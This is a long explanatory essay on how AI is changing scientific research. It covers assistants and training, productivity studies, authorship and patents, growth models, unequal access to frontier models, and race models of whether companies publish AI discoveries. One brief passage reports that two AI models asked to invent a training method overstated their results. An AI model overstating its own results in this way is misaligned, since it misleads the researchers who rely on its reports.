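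The evidence that AI can stand in for a colleague is stronger outside science. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025), 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble worked on new products, alone or in pairs, with access to AI assigned at random. Individuals with AI did as well as pairs without it.

Research assistants seem the most exposed to automation, since they do the data cleaning, coding and literature searches that AI now does in minutes. Economists usually thank their assistants in print, and *AI and the research assistant* (Fourie, 2026) uses these acknowledgements to track assistants in 24 series of working papers up to October 2026. In the series from institutions such as universities and central banks, the share of papers thanking an assistant stayed between 27% and 32% from 2022, while the share disclosing AI use rose from zero to about one in six.

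Fourie also compared papers by the same economist. Those that disclosed AI use named 0.55 more assistants than the others, a large difference given that the others averaged 0.83. The difference came entirely from papers that used AI for work such as coding or data analysis, which were also longer, mostly because of their appendices. Papers that used AI only for writing named no more assistants than usual. This fits the growth phase of the team-size model, in which cheaper work leads to bigger studies. But economists may use AI on ambitious projects that would have needed more help without it. The acknowledgements also don't show hours or pay, and one assistant may appear on three papers after spending a few weeks on each.

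### Hiring, and young workers in general

There is little direct evidence that AI has changed the hiring of scientists. Major US research universities accepted 15% fewer doctoral applicants for autumn 2026 than a year earlier, the second substantial fall in a row (Miller and Smith, *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations*), but uncertainty over federal research funding is a likelier cause than AI. Barely half of the young US scientists surveyed for *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) say they are likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from how they felt six months earlier.

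The better-known figures concern young workers in general. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 16% and notes that economic contraction may explain falling demand for such work. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) also challenges the timing. Even if AI did cause the gap, the figure would not apply to doctoral students, because their places depend on grants and admissions decisions rather than on what a company expects to earn from them.

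### Whether scientists who use AI produce more

A 2025 study in *Science* by Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers posted more preprints after they began using AI. It dated adoption to the first month in which a detector flagged one of a researcher's abstracts as AI-assisted. In *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) showed that this rule can produce an apparent increase where none exists. If each paper has a probability *p* of being flagged, a month with *n* papers has a probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* of at least one flag. The first flag therefore tends to come in a busy month. The month before, used as the baseline, has no flags by definition and so tends to be quiet.

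In simulations of researchers whose output never changed, the method still showed a significant gain 99.8% of the time. Flagging real abstracts that contained "data", "paper" or "find" produced as large an apparent gain as using the AI detector.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, replied with designs that avoid the problem. They compared the output of researchers flagged in 2023 in the first half of 2024 with their output in the first half of 2022. Output rose by 17% to 25%, depending on how strict the detector was, while the same test on data from before ChatGPT found no rise. A more conservative comparison, with similarly productive researchers whom the detector had not yet flagged, gave an increase of about 7%. They don't claim that AI caused the rise, since early adopters may differ from other researchers. The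 figures also reflect the much weaker models of 2023 and 2024.

Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists from February and March 2026. The 20% who regularly used coding agents had posted about 75% more working papers in six months than others in the same discipline and at the same career stage, but had not submitted more papers to journals. The extra papers may not yet have been ready to submit, or agents may help more with starting a project than with finishing it. The respondents had signed up for a study that offered free access to Claude, so they were probably keener on AI than most social scientists.

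A more dramatic result still circulates but is not evidence, because MIT disowned the paper reporting it in 2025 and said it had no confidence in the data or the findings. In 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, had reported that AI greatly increased the number of new materials discovered at a large company's laboratory.

### How beginners would learn

Even if the number of assistants stays the same, they may learn less. Beginners traditionally start with small, well-defined jobs such as cleaning data, writing routine code or proving minor results, and AI can now do many of these. But noticing that an AI system has dropped the wrong rows from a dataset takes skill, which people have usually gained by cleaning data themselves.

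Automation could also weaken the incentive to train junior researchers, a problem the economists Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo have modelled. A senior researcher trains a junior partly because the junior's work is useful. Suppose a student's work on a dataset saves the supervisor 20 hours and takes ten hours of supervision. The supervisor gains ten hours and the student gains training. If an AI agent could do the same work with one hour of the supervisor's attention, the student would save the supervisor only that hour and still need ten hours of supervision, a net loss of nine hours for the supervisor. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025), a model of the market for research assistants, predicts that employers in data-heavy fields will advertise less for data-processing skills and more for skill in managing AI.

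In a randomised trial by Anthropic, software developers who used AI to work with a programming library that was new to them learned less than those who worked without it, and saved little time. PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity* reports that those with AI took 23 minutes and those without took 25, a difference that could easily be chance. In a quiz straight afterwards, the developers who had used AI averaged 50%, against 67% for the others. Those who asked the AI for explanations did better than those who let it write the code. A quiz minutes after a first lesson can't show what happens over five years of doctoral training.

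AI can also teach. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a study of call-centre workers who apparently learned from using an AI assistant, since during outages they still handled chats faster than before they had it. For *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026), Wang, Liang and colleagues randomly chose about half of 31,000 preprints and emailed their authors AI-written criticism. This raised the number of revisions over the next month by 12.55%, or about one extra revision for every 200 papers. The effect was statistically significant among early-career authors, who often have fewer colleagues to ask, but not among more experienced ones. However, revising a paper doesn't prove that the author learned from the criticism.

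These results are compatible, because beginners seem to learn when AI comments on their work or explains its own, and to learn less when it does the work for them. Universities could therefore keep giving students problems that AI has already solved, as mathematics courses have always done with theorems whose proofs are known. But supervisors would no longer get useful results from that work, so someone else would have to pay for it as education. Otherwise the shortage would eventually extend to team leaders. Fourie assumes in his model that the leader's judgment is fixed, but he warns that automation could erode it if future leaders learn to judge by doing team members' work.

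### Authors and inventors

Careers in science depend on credit, but many journals do not accept AI as an author. They follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which requires an author to contribute substantially to the work, help write or revise the paper, approve the final version and answer for its accuracy. The committee says that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility, and it asks people to disclose any use of AI. A journal that follows these rules would have to remove Claude's name from Anthropic's mathematical papers.

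Authorship rules work less well when AI does most of the work. Fourie is the only author of *AI and the research assistant*, but according to a note in the paper, Google's Gemini 4 Argon drafted the text, Claude Fable coordinated the revision and edited it, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra assisted with the code. The byline identifies Fourie as the person responsible for the paper, but a hiring committee can no longer use it to determine who wrote the text. If someone had typed a single prompt and an AI system had done everything else, it is doubtful that anyone would have contributed enough to be an author.

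Disclosure also depends on honesty. About 21% of the economics papers in Fourie's sample from July to October 2026 disclosed AI use, whereas 81% of the social scientists in Anthropic's survey had used AI for research at some point. The two groups aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many authors don't disclose their AI use. They have a reason not to, since experiments have found that people think less of workers who use AI.

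Patent law also requires a human inventor. A US appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that only a natural person can be an inventor, and the UK Supreme Court reached the same conclusion in 2023. The US patent office's November 2025 guidance treats AI as an instrument, like laboratory equipment. The test is whether a person conceived the invention, meaning they formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention.

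Nobody can validly patent a treatment in the United States unless a person conceived it, which could be hard to show for some of AI's successes. For example, Co-Scientist, not Gary Peltz, proposed the two drugs that worked in his liver tests. Journals ask scientists to disclose what the AI did, but a paper that credits an AI system with the decisive idea could later help a rival challenge the patent.

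## What society could gain and lose

Most people will notice automated research only through its results, such as new medicines, cheaper goods or new weapons. The best-known forecast of the benefits is by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicts that AI will fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten.

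### How progress in biology could speed up

Amodei's timeline begins only when "powerful AI" exists. He defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks and can direct laboratory robots or people. Its owner could run millions of copies, each thinking 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and stresses that it would do everything a biologist does, including designing experiments, rather than only analysing data.

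Amodei thinks that about one major discovery a year accounts for more than half of the progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools, such as gene editing, better microscopes and cheap genome sequencing. He believes they could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. As evidence, he notes that the same few people tend to make them, often in small projects that nobody expected much from, and that many could have been made years earlier. Many of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so AI biologists could pursue hundreds at once.

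His main example, the 25 years between the discovery of CRISPR's repeats and the gene-editing tool, only partly supports his argument. In 2005 three groups noticed that the DNA between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, a clue that the repeats belong to a bacterial immune system. Finding the match took only a computer search, so AI could have done it as soon as scientists had sequenced enough viruses. But the sequencing took years, and getting from the match to the tool took seven more years of mostly laboratory work.

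Amodei accepts that slow experiments and a shortage of clean data will limit the pace of research, so he predicts a tenfold speed-up and is very sceptical of 100 years' progress in one year.

Amodei also concedes that trials are slow and regulation adds delay, but he blames much of the delay on weak drugs. If a cancer drug adds only a few months of life, researchers need a huge trial to distinguish its effect from chance. A drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many patients, and regulators can approve it faster. He therefore thinks that a very effective drug could get through the process in about a year.

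### Rentosertib's path to approval

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, reports the company's timetable. The dates after 2026 are plans that assume the drug works.

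| Step | Date | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Company identifies the target protein | End of 2019 | |
| First patient in the final (Phase III) trial | September 2026 | Almost 7 years |
| Last patient joins | November 2028 | 26 months |
| First results | December 2029 | 13 months |
| Application for approval | March 2030 | 3 months |
| Approval | September 2030 | 6 months |

Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said that AI gets the company from nothing to a candidate drug in 9 to 18 months, but that "after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic." Even if AI had produced the candidate instantly, it would have saved at most 18 months out of almost 11 years.

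Some of the remaining time is due to recruitment rather than biology. The trial needs 320 patients from about 50 sites, so each site has to find only one patient every four months. Better recruitment could shorten the 26 months, which supports Amodei's complaint about needless delay. But each patient takes the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, which would use up Amodei's whole year even if recruitment and approval were instant.

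The drug could also fail. Insilico Medicine reported that in an earlier trial, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks. That is encouraging because the disease normally reduces lung capacity, but the trial had only 71 patients in four groups. The company dosed the first patient in the final trial in September (Insilico Medicine, 2026).

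Amodei lists a doubling of the human lifespan, to about 150 years, among the possible benefits. Nobody could confirm such a doubling within a decade by waiting to see how long people live. He suggests that researchers would need reliable biological markers of ageing to test such treatments quickly.

### What economists' growth models predict

Faster research could also make whole economies grow faster. In standard growth models, output per person rises as researchers find new ideas. Because ideas get harder to find, steady growth requires more and more researchers, and population growth limits how many there can be. If computers can do research, spending on computers can add research labour, and this limit disappears.

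The models then contain two feedback loops. AI speeds up AI research, and a richer economy pays for more computers and more research. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, growth becomes explosive if every dollar spent on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output.

Each doubling of output then takes less time than the one before. If the first took four years, the second two and the third one, all the later doublings would fit into one more year, and output would be infinite after eight. Economists call this a singularity. Output can't literally become infinite, so a singularity marks the point at which the model stops describing the world. A simple simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) produced a singularity within six years when AI did all software research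 and 5% of the work in other sectors.

The number of AIs doing research matters as well as their ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) shows that more capable AI can take over more kinds of task but doesn't add any AI workers. To add workers, companies need more computers or more efficient AI. In the paper's model, growth cannot stay exponential if the number of AIs doing research is fixed.

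What keeps growth finite in many models is work that machines cannot do. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call these tasks "weak links". Free, unlimited software does not build a house if there are no electricians. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *s* of the economy, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

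The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential and total output stays finite. If σ is 1 or more, unlimited output from a single task makes total output unlimited.

| What AI does with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
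| Desk work (a third of GDP) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% of the economy | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

With the σ of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti mainly use, unlimited AI desk work would raise output by about 19%, which they round down to 18%. With a σ of 0.75, it would more than triple output, so the reassuring result depends heavily on one uncertain number. The formula also leaves out any further gain from people who move to the remaining tasks after AI replaces them.

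The same paper simulates an economy in which AI also automates the search for ideas. If machines keep improving at their historical pace across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential task always requires people, in which case growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at that task. These figures come from a preliminary draft. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that automation will come sooner than the paper assumes. It predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario of another version of the paper.

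Past growth supports the lower figures. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a desktop computer today has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet US income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year. But people still had to do most tasks themselves, and the more of these tasks AI can do, the less useful the past 50 years are as a guide. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation spreads fast enough.

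Trammell and Korinek, in a review of models of economic growth, conclude that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all production, including making more machines. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it. Even if growth stays modest, GDP could be a poor measure of the benefit, since people might value several more decades of healthy life more than higher incomes.

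### Harms that arrive before defences

Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may speed up the harms. Growth accelerates only when AI has automated the vast majority of tasks, whereas an attacker can do great damage through a single weak point, such as the financial system or a virology laboratory. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that the same powerful AI he hopes will cure diseases raises "civilizational concerns".

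Attackers would probably have the largest advantage over defenders in biology. Someone who used AI to design a dangerous virus would not need to run a trial, but the public would have to wait for a tested vaccine, as it did for most of 2020 with COVID-19. Software is easier to defend because AI can write a fix as fast as it finds a flaw, though people still have to install it. The risk of helping attackers is a reason to delay publishing some discoveries.

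### Results that nobody understands

People can benefit from a discovery without understanding it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. Trials have shown that many other poorly understood drugs are safe and effective, and a computer can likewise confirm a proof that nobody can follow.

Much of the purpose of mathematics is understanding. Dimitris Koukoulopoulos, a mathematician at the University of Montreal, argues that a theorem is most useful once mathematicians have absorbed its ideas. In *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (2026), he worries that competition between companies rewards speed and spectacular results instead. AI systems might keep building on each other's theorems without any person understanding them, but people would then find it harder to choose where research should go next. Where conclusions can't be tested quickly,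 as with forecasts of a new tax's effects, people would also have to take them on trust.

### Research crowding into topics with plenty of data

Scientists may also neglect questions that AI is poorly suited to. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) looked for this in 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The team trained a language model to recognise, from titles and abstracts, which papers used AI, and checked a sample of its classifications against experts' labels. The model identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total.

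Researchers measured the breadth of research by turning each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, in which papers on similar topics lie close together. They then drew random batches of papers and measured how far each batch spread. Papers that used AI spread 4.63% less than other papers, with some narrowing in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited each other 22% less than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Groups of scientists seem to have gathered around popular results without building on each other's work, and some probably duplicated it.

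Individual scientists have good reasons to use AI. Those who did published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and led their first project 1.37 years earlier. The crowding of research into certain topics had little to do with how popular or well funded those topics already were, and much more to do with how much data was available.

The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, and AI papers are less than 1% of the total, so it doesn't mean that science as a whole has narrowed by that much. Some of the difference may come from wording, since abstracts that mention neural networks resemble each other whatever their topic. Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Their evidence comes mostly from older machine learning, which needs large datasets, and their results for language models are preliminary.

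Newer AI could reduce the problem by collecting data where little exists. Griffin and colleagues point to a chronic shortage of data on soils, the deep ocean and the informal economy, and suggest that language models could extract more data from archives and old papers. But someone has to be willing to pay for the data, and Google DeepMind itself looks for problems that already have plenty of it.

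### Unequal access to the strongest models

Access to the best AI increasingly depends on where a scientist works. Hammersley (2026) argues in *Frontier models, transparency and trust* that the best models, and the computing power to use them, are available only to a few people, often just the developer's own staff. For example, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with an internal model that it described as significantly more capable than its public one. Koukoulopoulos fears a two-tier system in which even the most expensive subscription does not provide what a company's own researchers use.

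A short delay in releasing a model can give a company a large advantage. If *time horizons* double every 3.6 months, a model six months ahead of the public ones can complete tasks about three times as long. The company keeps an advantage after releasing that model if it already has a newer one. Young scientists may suffer most. Julia Stadlmann spent two years improving a record on the gaps between prime numbers that had stood for more than a decade, and AI-assisted efforts surpassed her result within days.

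Private laboratories have led parts of science before. Hammersley calls Bell Labs, an American telephone company's research centre, one of the most important of the twentieth century. Bell Labs' rivals usually each had an advantage in one technology, but a general-purpose AI model could give its owner an advantage in many fields at once.

OpenAI offers academics free access to ChatGPT through a plan for researchers. In 2025 it promised a group of 15 institutions, including Harvard, MIT and Oxford, $50 million in grants, computing and access to its models. Free access helps most at universities that could not afford a subscription. It doesn't include the company's internal models, and a laboratory that builds its methods around a free service has little protection if the company withdraws it. Scientists also have to trust the company with their unpublished ideas. Koukoulopoulos wants strong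 guarantees that prompts and uploaded documents can't reach systems that might reproduce the work.

### A public institution like CERN

He instead proposes a publicly funded institution modelled on CERN, the laboratory near Geneva where European countries share particle accelerators that few could afford alone. It would run frontier AI systems for academic research and give every researcher free basic access. Those with larger projects would apply for teams of AI agents and more computing power. It would also protect confidential data and could give more weight to checking, credit and explanation than a company does.

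Koukoulopoulos thinks the European Union and Canada could lead the project, because their relationship is deepening and both are already paying for AI infrastructure. Canada has committed C$2 billion over five years to AI computing. The EU is offering up to €10 billion in public money for as many as seven large computing centres, and expects at least €20 billion more to follow.

Cost is one objection to publicly funded AI for research. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta made more than $300 billion of capital investments in 2025, largely in data centres, and the European money also has to serve industry. An AI model can also fall behind within months, whereas physicists can use an accelerator for decades and no company is building a larger collider than CERN's. If a committee took half a year to award computing time, the winners might start work on an outdated model. A government that paid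 for the strongest model might want to classify some of its discoveries.

The institution could still be useful without matching the companies. It could run models that anyone can download, and spend its money on computing time for scientists instead of on training. That would do much to protect unpublished ideas and would free researchers from a company's priorities. It would do much less to narrow the gap between public and internal models because, as Koukoulopoulos accepts, public AI can't stop companies from using their own models to pursue scientific results.

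## The case for publishing AI discoveries openly

A scientist who can't use a company's internal model can still use what the model finds if the company publishes it. Most of the reasons for open publication are older than AI. Other people can catch mistakes in a published result, build on it and prepare for any danger it reveals. The benefits also reach people who don't own the AI, and the public can consider the result when making decisions. These arguments are stronger for some discoveries than for others, and competition between companies complicates them.

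### Catching errors and building on results

AI systems do not reliably assess their own research. When Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method, both overstated their results. Publication lets people who have no stake in such claims examine them. For example, biologists could point to earlier research on Anthropic's repeating DNA pattern only because the company had announced the pattern.

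Instead of publishing, a company could hire outside experts to review its discoveries in confidence. They would catch many mistakes, but the company would choose the reviewers and what they saw, and nobody knows in advance who will notice a problem. This limitation matters less for a formal proof than for an experiment, where the mistake may be in how someone handled cells.

The Riemann hypothesis is the best recent example of building on a published AI result. Alpöge and Claude might have succeeded without the idea OpenAI had announced, but it at least gave them a place to start. A rival ended up with the more famous theorem, which also shows why a company might hesitate to publish.

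### Preparing defences

People can't defend themselves against a danger they don't know about. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing to help defenders repair the affected systems. It announced the danger publicly but sent the details of unrepaired flaws privately, which shows that a public warning can leave out instructions for an attack.

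However, a warning can speed up competitors. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds evidence of a danger and decides whether to publish a warning. The warning helps defenders reduce the risk of an accident that would hurt the whole industry. But advanced laboratories make dangerous findings more often, so a warning also gives a rival reason to think the laboratory is ahead and to hurry. Advanced laboratories lose the most when a rival hurries, so they stay silent more often.

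For example, suppose that 60% of laboratories with such evidence are advanced, and that the rival hurries only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the laboratory behind a warning is advanced. With one choice of costs and rewards, advanced laboratories publish 10% of their dangerous findings, the others publish 15%, and the rival hurries after half of the warnings. If a government subsidy then raises a laboratory's total reward for a warning by half, advanced laboratories publish 15%, the others publish 22.5%, and the rival hurries after 75% of the warnings. There are 1.5 times as many warnings, but the rival hurries 2.25 times as often.

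Ding also proves that voluntary warnings make an accident less likely, even though they speed up the rival, if a laboratory's only reward for a warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too. If warning didn't lower that risk, the laboratory would keep quiet. Subsidies can break this guarantee. They reduce the risk only when the laboratory has little to lose from an accident, and only up to a point.

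In the model, a rival learns about progress only indirectly, but Anthropic published test scores alongside its warning. Rivals respond to news of progress. For example, OpenAI reports that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

### Benefits beyond the owner of the AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* weighed the short-run and long-run effects of publishing AI research and code. Ideas are "non-rival", meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others. Releasing existing knowledge therefore lets more people use it in the short run, at little expense. Bostrom expected only a small gain because leading developers already published so much. Those developers now keep their strongest models and many of their methods private, so the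 gain from openness could be larger today.

Clifford Cocks's secret encryption method shows what secrecy can cost, since businesses and ordinary people got no use from it until academics rediscovered it.

Over a longer period, openness could reduce the supply of new ideas, because a company that can't profit from a discovery has less reason to pay for the research. Bostrom gives several reasons why some incentive would remain. Copying takes time, so the discoverer keeps a head start. The discoverer may also own something the idea makes more valuable. For example, a mining company that invents a better way to extract ore gains from its own deposits even if rivals copy the technique. Talented researchers also prefer employers who let them publish. AI companies have all of these incentives, and a published theorem also advertises the model they sell.

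Bostrom's best guess is that progress speeds up when a developer chooses to be more open. He is unsure what effect a rule pushing every developer towards openness would have, since it could reduce how much companies invest.

Open publication is harder to justify in medicine. The final trial of rentosertib will take years, and few investors would pay for such a trial if any rival could sell the drug afterwards. Patents usually solve this problem, but they require a human inventor, so a company whose AI system conceived a drug on its own may have a reason to hide how it found the drug.

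### Secret results and public decisions

Legislators can't respond to discoveries they haven't heard about, and they can do little with claims that only the company making them can check. For example, METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration is directly relevant to how urgently governments should act, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence.

OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models, and outsiders soon offered other explanations for the sudden improvement. A government that had seen only OpenAI's interpretation might have concluded too much from it.

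Bostrom distinguishes openness about what AI can do, and about a developer's plans, from openness about how to build it. The first kind helps societies prepare and doesn't require a company to publish its code. It may also make rivals hurry, and it would show a government when to take over a leading project, which could be good or bad depending on the government.

### Long-run costs of openness about AI itself

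Bostrom's main objection to openness is that it makes the race closer when developers are near to building superintelligence. If they all have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data. Suppose making a finished system safe takes six more months. A developer with a year's lead can do the work and still be first, but one with a month's lead must skip the work or let a competitor overtake it. The same problem arises if safety measures make an AI system slower. The more competitors are close behind, the more likely at least one is to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

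In the long run, openness also makes it less likely that one small group will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself, and it lets outsiders work on safety. Bostrom thinks outsiders may be especially useful there, because developers can more easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe than about what it can do, which tests soon reveal. He is less convinced that many competing AI systems would keep each other in check, since systems built from the same open code might share a flaw.

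His conclusions depend on what developers share. He considers openness about safety methods clearly good, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else, and generally welcomes openness about goals and governance. Openness about algorithms and code could increase the risk of a catastrophe. But someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a reason to accept more of that risk, because almost 1% of the population dies each year and faster progress might save some of those people.

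This objection applies much more to discoveries about AI than to the rest of science. A better training method could help a rival a lot in building a stronger model, while a proof about prime numbers would help little. Bostrom also allows that early openness may do little harm, because the information would spread anyway before the final stage of the race. If AI takes over AI research within a year or two, as some forecasters expect, publishing new training methods now may no longer be early enough for this to hold.

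### Models of sharing in a race

Philosophers have used mathematical models to explain why competing scientists share their work. In *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract* (2017), Michael Strevens argues that the "priority rule", which gives all the credit to whoever finishes first, discourages scientists from sharing what they know before they finish, even though sharing would bring the discovery sooner. Sharing can raise everyone's chance of succeeding without changing who is likely to win. Strevens therefore thinks self-interested scientists should agree to a social contract that requires it.

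The argument depends on how much sharing helps each competitor. Suppose a laboratory makes a discovery at a constant rate of λ per month. The probability that it is still waiting after *t* months is e^(−λt), and its average wait is 1/λ months. If laboratories A and B race each other, then

P(A is first) = λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B)

and the average wait until one of them succeeds is 1/(λ_A + λ_B).

| | A's monthly rate | B's monthly rate | Chance that A is first | Average wait |
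|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shares | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2/3 | 3.3 months |
| Sharing doubles both rates | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2/3 | 1.7 months |
| Sharing lifts both rates to 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1/2 | 1.7 months |

The public gets the discovery equally early in both cases of sharing. A loses nothing if sharing doubles both rates, but it loses a sixth of the prize, on average, if sharing lets B catch up. In the second case, if A cares only about winning, it won't share unless someone pays it at least that much. This case is probably closer to AI development, where the leader has more to teach its rivals than to learn from them.

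A strong third competitor can change A's decision. Suppose laboratory C has a rate of 0.4 and learns nothing from the other two. If nobody shares, A's chance of winning is 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. If A and B share and both reach 0.3, A's chance rises to 0.3/1.0, or 30%. A should now share with B, but privately, because if open publication also lifted C's rate to 0.5, A's chance would fall to about 27%. Laboratories can therefore have good reasons to form alliances but no reason to publish.

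Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, argues that scientists often don't need a contract to make them share results, because they can claim credit for each stage of a project. In one of his examples, a project has two stages worth 16 points of credit each, and one scientist works three times as fast as the other. Both do best by publishing each stage as they finish it, which gives the faster scientist an expected 24 points and the slower one 8. If only one of them hides the first stage, that scientist's expected credit falls, to 23.25 for the faster one or 5.75 for the slower one.

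In another example, the two scientists are equally fast, but the second stage takes a third as long as the first and earns the same credit. Each expects 16 points if both publish, but one who hides the first stage while the other publishes expects 17. Both therefore hide it. They still expect 16 points each, and the project takes longer because they duplicate each other's work. Heesen proves more generally that publishing is in a scientist's interest if the credit per month of expected work never rises from one stage to the next.

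AI companies get credit for a theorem as soon as they publish it, but they earn most of their money at the end of a different project, when they sell a stronger model. Heesen's reasoning implies that they should publish theorems and hide training methods, which is roughly what they do. A norm of openness that works for mathematicians may therefore have little effect on the discoveries that matter most in the race to build AI.

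Economists have found similar effects among companies. In Kim and Poggi (2025), *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, a company that makes an interim breakthrough can patent it and license it to a rival, or keep it secret. If the company patents it, the rival learns how far the company has got, so it can adjust its own research and may get a cheaper licence. Companies hide their breakthroughs when the prize for winning is very large and the law strongly protects those who were already using an invention in secret. This secrecy slows innovation. Limiting monopoly profits could therefore encourage openness, as long as the prize remains large enough to pay for the research.

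Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti's *Information Disclosure in Preemption Races* studies companies that compete to be the first to invest in a risky project. It finds that policies that promote disclosure equally for all companies may backfire, especially when competition is severe.

### What to publish when an AI did the work

Even when a company publishes, others may not be able to check its claims. A formal proof contains most of what they need to verify it, and they can do so without knowing which model wrote it or how often the model failed. But if the company also claims that its model found the proof from a single prompt, others need the prompt, the number of attempts and some way to run the model to check that claim.

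Publishing failed attempts matters most in research that relies on statistics. Suppose an AI agent runs independent tests of 100 ideas that are all wrong, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. On average, the agent will get five false positives, and the chance of at least one is over 99%. A paper that reported only those results would look convincing. People can mislead themselves in the same way, but an agent can do it faster because it can run 100 analyses overnight.

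Other scientists can judge from the cost whether they could use the same method. Anyone can afford a $3 calculation, but one that costs $3 million is useful mainly to a few companies. If the company used an internal model, it could let independent researchers run the same prompts on that model. They might not get the same answer, since a model's output can vary between runs, but they could estimate how often the model succeeds.

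*Disclosure is not documentation* makes a related distinction between disclosure, which tells readers that the researchers used AI, and documentation, which records the task, the model, the prompts or type of prompts, what the researchers did with the output and how they verified it. Because AI now helps researchers decide what to study, Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, proposes that they keep a short record during the work so that others could check the choices AI shaped.

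UC OSPO Network's *who did the thinking* reviewed 547 environmental science papers from 2024 to 2026 that used language models. The papers routinely named the model but almost never recorded which methods it had suggested or which suggestions the researchers had rejected. *Moving from disclosure to substance in AI transparency*, a study of preprints, found that more authors now disclose AI use, but those who do don't reliably share their code or data.

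Some researchers oppose strict AI disclosure requirements. *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship* points out that a typical writing project can involve hundreds of prompts, and that the many hours needed to collect and edit them could push honest authors into disclosing nothing. Turner (2026), in *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, adds that journals can't enforce the rules and that reviewers must check the evidence anyway. But he agrees with the *Journal of the American College of Cardiology* that authors should use their methods section to describe any AI they used to conduct the research. The journal doesn't require a separate disclosure.

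These objections apply more to publishing every request to an AI for help with a sentence than to documenting automated research. An agent that does most of the research can save its own log, so keeping a record takes little effort. A company may still refuse to publish the log because competitors could learn from it how the internal model works.

### The flood of papers

A different objection is that science can't absorb what AI already produces. In a 2025 study of more than 15 million biomedical abstracts, Dmitry Kobak and colleagues looked for words, such as "delves", that suddenly became more common after ChatGPT's release. They estimated that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024. Using AI to polish an abstract doesn't make the research bad, but newer tools can write the whole paper.

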